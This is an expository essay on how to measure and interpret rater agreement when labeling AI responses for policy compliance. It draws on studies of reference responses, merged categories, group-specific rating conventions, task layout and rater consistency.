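A team can add a pass mark to a ranking by including reference responses whose status it already knows. Suppose the policy's writers decide that a reply about banning cars only just complies, and raters rank it together with responses A, B and C. Ruth and Owen both put B first, then the reference, then A and C. Both rankings imply that A is a violation, even though Owen would have passed it, because the reference replaces his own threshold. Hal still ranks A first, so his ranking implies that A complies, and the disagreement about how to read the rule remains.

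Two references, one compliant and one violating, are better than one, because a response can be more severe than a barely compliant reference without being a violation. In the earlier worked example, B, A and C had severity scores of 0, 1.10 and 3.30. If the compliant reference scores 0.8 and the violating reference scores 1.6, B passes, C fails and A is undecided. The policy's writers would have to judge A themselves or add a reference closer to the boundary between compliance and violation. If a known violation scores as less severe than a known compliant response, the raters are probably ranking something other than compliance.

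Borderline cases remain hard to judge even with references. With those scores, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 57% of raters would judge A worse than the compliant reference, so two raters would make the same choice only 51% of the time. The references should also answer the same prompt as the responses they sort, so that raters are less likely to have to compare different kinds of violation.

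The beef item shows how a reference can lower agreement. Suppose the policy writers had judged C barely acceptable, and a response passed if a participant ranked it at least as high as C.

| Response | Agreement from the original flags | Agreement with C as the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 74% |
| B | 86% | 74% |
| D | 51% | 56% |

Agreement on D rises a little because the participants no longer use their own cut-offs. Agreement on A and B falls because a few people preferred C to one of them, even though most of those people accepted both. Using the reference removes differences in strictness, but it also reveals differences in ranking that the flags had hidden. In a real compliance task, raters would rank by the policy instead of by preference, which might reduce the differences in ranking.

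A reference response can't serve as a pass mark if nobody knows whether it is acceptable. Bansal and colleagues compared every system's responses with the older model's, but nobody had established whether the older model's responses were acceptable.

A team that hasn't collected its data yet can avoid conversion by asking annotators for both a comparison and a label. The dataset *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has both for 1,350 pairs of responses about how AI agents handle private information. Annotators chose the better response in each pair and marked whether each response leaked information or left out something it should have included. Raw agreement was 78.1% for the choices (kappa 0.606) and 78.4% for the leak labels (kappa 0.558).

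For omissions, raw agreement was 75.8%, but kappa was only 0.120. *PrivacyAlign* attributes the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in 16.5% of responses. But the published figures also imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Annotators hadn't seen the agent's earlier steps, so they mostly judged what was missing from a response by comparing it with the other response in the pair. Their omission labels were therefore partly comparative and might have changed if the response had been paired with a different one.

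The same thing can happen with acceptability flags. In another CoVal item, a user wanted a scene in which a villain uses an ethnic slur. One participant flagged three of the four responses, then explained that they weren't completely unacceptable but seemed careless after the first one. A team that needs independent labels should therefore collect them before showing raters the responses side by side.

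## Whether higher agreement means a better measure of compliance

A team that has tried several formats on its own raters will want to keep the one with the highest agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that raters who agree consistently probably understand the guidelines in the same way and will keep applying them that way. In compliance work, low agreement also limits how accurate raters can be. A policy is supposed to give each response one right label, so when two raters enter opposite labels, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 60% of responses, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%.

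High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. Two raters who agree on 90% of responses could be right 95% of the time on average, or 5% of the time if they share a misreading. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed projects tried to reach high agreement. Several of them said it doesn't imply correct labels, but felt they needed it to convince outsiders.

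### Agreement gained by asking for less

Merging categories can raise agreement by discarding distinctions. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators classified why the evidence for a scientific claim was insufficient. On the 215 examples that both considered insufficient, they chose the same subtype in 54.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.363. Merging the subtypes into "hard" and "non-hard" raised agreement to 93.0% and kappa to 0.714, though neither annotator had changed an answer. The merge was reasonable because the study's conclusions depended only on the two broad classes. A policy team could merge mild and severe breaches if it treats them the same way, but not if it withdraws a model only for severe ones.

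Another way is to ask an easier question. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Someone who wants to know whether models keep giving people the same ideas still needs the second question. For the car-ban reply, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether it mentions an argument against a ban, and that answer would miss the slant in its last sentence. (Acceptable ranges can have a similar effect, since wide ranges overlap whatever the raters think.)

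### Six groups with six rulebooks

Raters can also reach agreement by settling on conventions of their own. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six pairs of researchers, each pair working separately from the others on the same kind of data. Each pair rated replies in short conversations, most of them written by chatbots, from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, and each wrote its own guidelines, aiming for an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7.

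Groups 1 and 2 rated 50 replies independently, discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes, and rated the same 50 again in a new order until they reached the target. Their agreement dropped when they moved to 50 new replies, but it returned to 0.7 on the second attempt. Groups 3 to 6 got new replies after every discussion, and none reached the target. So some of the first two groups' success probably came from agreeing on particular replies they had already discussed.

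Researchers agreed more with their own group than with the other groups. Agreement between groups was fairly good on appropriateness, which everyone took to mean roughly that the reply made sense in context, but not on information content. Group 1 scored how specific a reply was, while Group 2 counted sentences and considered whether the information was valid. Group 1's guidelines give "I really miss them, now that they're gone" as an example of a 5. Under Group 2's rules, it would score about 2 or 3 because it is one sentence long.

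The sources of the replies also ranked differently under the two rulebooks. Human-written replies came fourth of ten for information in Group 1's average ratings and ninth in Group 2's. Both groups had met the agreement target, and their kappas alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

Lee and colleagues then gave each group's written guidelines to crowd workers. They kept only workers who had reached a kappa of 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task, but these workers agreed much less with one another on the larger task.

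| Quality rated | Both workers used Group 1's guidelines | Both used Group 2's | One used Group 1's, the other Group 2's | Both used Group 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Information | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

On information, workers who shared Group 1's guidelines agreed no more with one another than with workers who used Group 2's. Group 4's guidelines did best on information and humanlikeness, even though its researchers had missed the target. This is probably because those guidelines made all three scores depend on whether the reply made sense and related to the conversation, so the scores barely distinguished the three qualities. GPT-3's averages for the three qualities were 4.54, 4.31 and 4.53 in Group 4's ratings, compared with 4.56, 2.56 and 4.95 in Group 6's.

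The experiment was small, the researchers were all co-authors of the paper, and Lee and colleagues had deliberately kept the starting definitions vague. Teams working from a detailed policy would have less room to interpret it differently. But with a rule like "be objective", two contractors could each report a kappa of 0.7 and still give the same AI model very different violation rates.

Adding a new rater is an easy way to look for such private conventions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all gave the same answer on 62% of items when judging whether stigma was present. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them, and the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. This suggests that the earlier agreement depended partly on habits the newcomer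 hadn't learned from the guidelines, though it doesn't show who was right.

### Asking about features or about the rule

The standard way to make a vague rule more reliable is to split it into factual questions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this can change the verdict. They wrote four short codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. An item broke a code if it had any of its three listed features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

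Each code had 2,000 items. Twenty people said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. Another 20 read the code and said whether the item violated it. The researchers counted a violation for anyone in the first group who reported at least one feature, so in principle the two methods should give the same result.

The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, the setting closest to AI outputs.

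Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. Telling people the purpose of the feature questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't close it. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after the features, or whether the question was about compliance or violation. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they apply a rule, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. This explanation fits dress codes better than meals, but meals had one of the largest gaps.

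The experiment also doesn't rule out that some of the gap arises because three questions give a rater three chances to say yes by mistake. If a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting each feature in an item that has none of them, and the errors are independent, the if-then rule will produce a false violation 27% of the time.

Models trained on the feature answers reproduced the difference, flagging too many items relative to people's direct verdicts. Training on those answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

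Raters applying a policy could therefore agree perfectly on every sub-question, and the combined verdict could still be harsher than the one people would give directly. Direct verdicts are too lenient if the policy bans anything with one of the listed features, but the if-then rule is too strict if the policy leaves room for judgment. The policy's writers can find out which applies by judging a sample of responses directly and comparing their verdicts with the combined answers. The gap between direct and combined verdicts may also be smaller in practice, since raters answering sub-questions for a compliance team usually know the rule.

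### How the screen changes the labels

The layout of a labeling task can change the violation rate even when the definitions and answer options stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labeling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
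|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen gave the lowest rate for both labels, perhaps because people ticked one box and moved on. When people went through the whole batch twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second pass, possibly because of fatigue. Kern and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

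They also compared the majority labels from different layouts. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech and between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language. Not all of this disagreement is due to layout, because two panels of three people would have disagreed on some tweets even with identical screens. No layout had a second panel, so the number of such tweets is unknown.

Kern and colleagues trained language models on the labels from each layout. Balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language, and was lowest with the single-screen labels. For hate speech it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, and no layout was clearly best. High agreement within one layout wouldn't show that it measures compliance better, because raters who see the same screen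 may take the same shortcut. Kern and colleagues suggest varying the layout across raters, which at least stops one screen design from determining the whole dataset.

### Same answer, different reasons

Raters can also choose the same answer for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the policy. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the optional comments that raters left while grading the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images. The 637 raters wrote 5,372 comments, on about 17% of their ratings.

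Many comments were about things the task hadn't asked raters to judge. Some raters treated a badly drawn face as disturbing, or as a sign that the person was in pain. Others judged the user's request as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Raters who noticed nudity tended not to mention other concerns, such as a stereotype in the same picture. Two people could therefore both enter a 3, one because of a stereotype and the other because of a mangled hand, and any agreement statistic would count them as agreeing.

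A third of the raters left no comments and 14% commented on more than 20 images each, so the comments can't show how common each reason was. Wang, Díaz and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the comments by moral theme and found slightly lower agreement where people expressed concern about care or purity. That result is shaky because GPT-4o was poor at recognizing purity when they tested it on posts that people had already labeled. They also suggest asking raters for a primary and a secondary concern. A compliance team could easily adapt this by asking raters to name the clause that a response breaks, then measuring agreement on the clause as well as on the verdict.

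### When the more reliable question is better

Low agreement is still unacceptable. If two raters' labels are unrelated, at least one rater is recording nothing about the responses that the other can detect, and a team that relies on a single rater can't defend any individual verdict. A team can learn more from a narrow question that people answer consistently than from a broad one they answer almost at random. In the ABC-Eval experiment, narrow labels also generally predicted students' overall opinions better than broad ratings did, though the narrow labels took far more time.

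How much better the narrow question is depends on the number of raters. Suppose raters' answers to a broad question about compliance correlate with one another at 0.2, but their errors are independent and cancel out when averaged over enough raters. Suppose also that their answers to a narrow question correlate at 0.8, but the feature it measures correlates with true compliance at only 0.7. The table gives the correlation between the average answer and true compliance.

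| Raters per response | Broad question | Narrow question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The narrow question is clearly the better measure with one rater, but the broad question is slightly better with four and much better with ten. Adding raters averages out noise, but it doesn't make up for what the narrow question leaves out. The broad question loses this advantage if raters share a misreading, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes.

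### Checks that don't rely on agreement

A team can check whether a rater is consistent by asking them to rate the same response again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported this check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. It proposes interpreting raters' consistency together with the agreement between them. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, they probably have stable differences of opinion or interpretation. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless.

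People who rate a response again too soon may just remember what they entered the first time. Abercrombie and colleagues planned to wait two weeks between ratings. Two earlier studies they reviewed found that consistency kept falling as the interval grew, so a team should report the interval along with the result.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a way to test a rater's consistency without repeating any comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Someone choosing at random within each pair would break this pattern in a quarter of triples, so a team needs many triples to judge one rater. Passing the test doesn't show that a rater is applying the policy, since a rater who always picks the longer response would pass both this test and a repeat test.

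Cases with known answers come closer to showing whether raters judge compliance correctly. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before they started, and all of them passed. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that unrepresentative cases will systematically miss problems. A compliance test made up of obvious violations, for example, would pass a rater who misjudges every borderline case. The policy's writers should include borderline responses and record why each one passes or fails. They should also keep some cases out of training so that the test doesn't measure the raters' memory instead.

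The remaining check is whether the labels predict something outside the rating task. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that labels of what tutors do should help predict or improve students' learning. For a harm scale, a team could have specialists determine whether the dangerous instructions in a sample of responses would work, then check whether the responses with working instructions had received higher grades. A model's accuracy on held-out labels from the same raters isn't an outside outcome, because the model can score well by repeating the raters' shared mistakes.

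The outcome used to check the labels also has to match what they are supposed to measure. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which people labeled emotions at specific moments in videos of faces, but practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could tell if someone was generally sad. A compliance team would make a similar mistake if it used user satisfaction to check objectivity labels, because a user who wants to ban cars may be satisfied with an answer slanted in favor of a ban.
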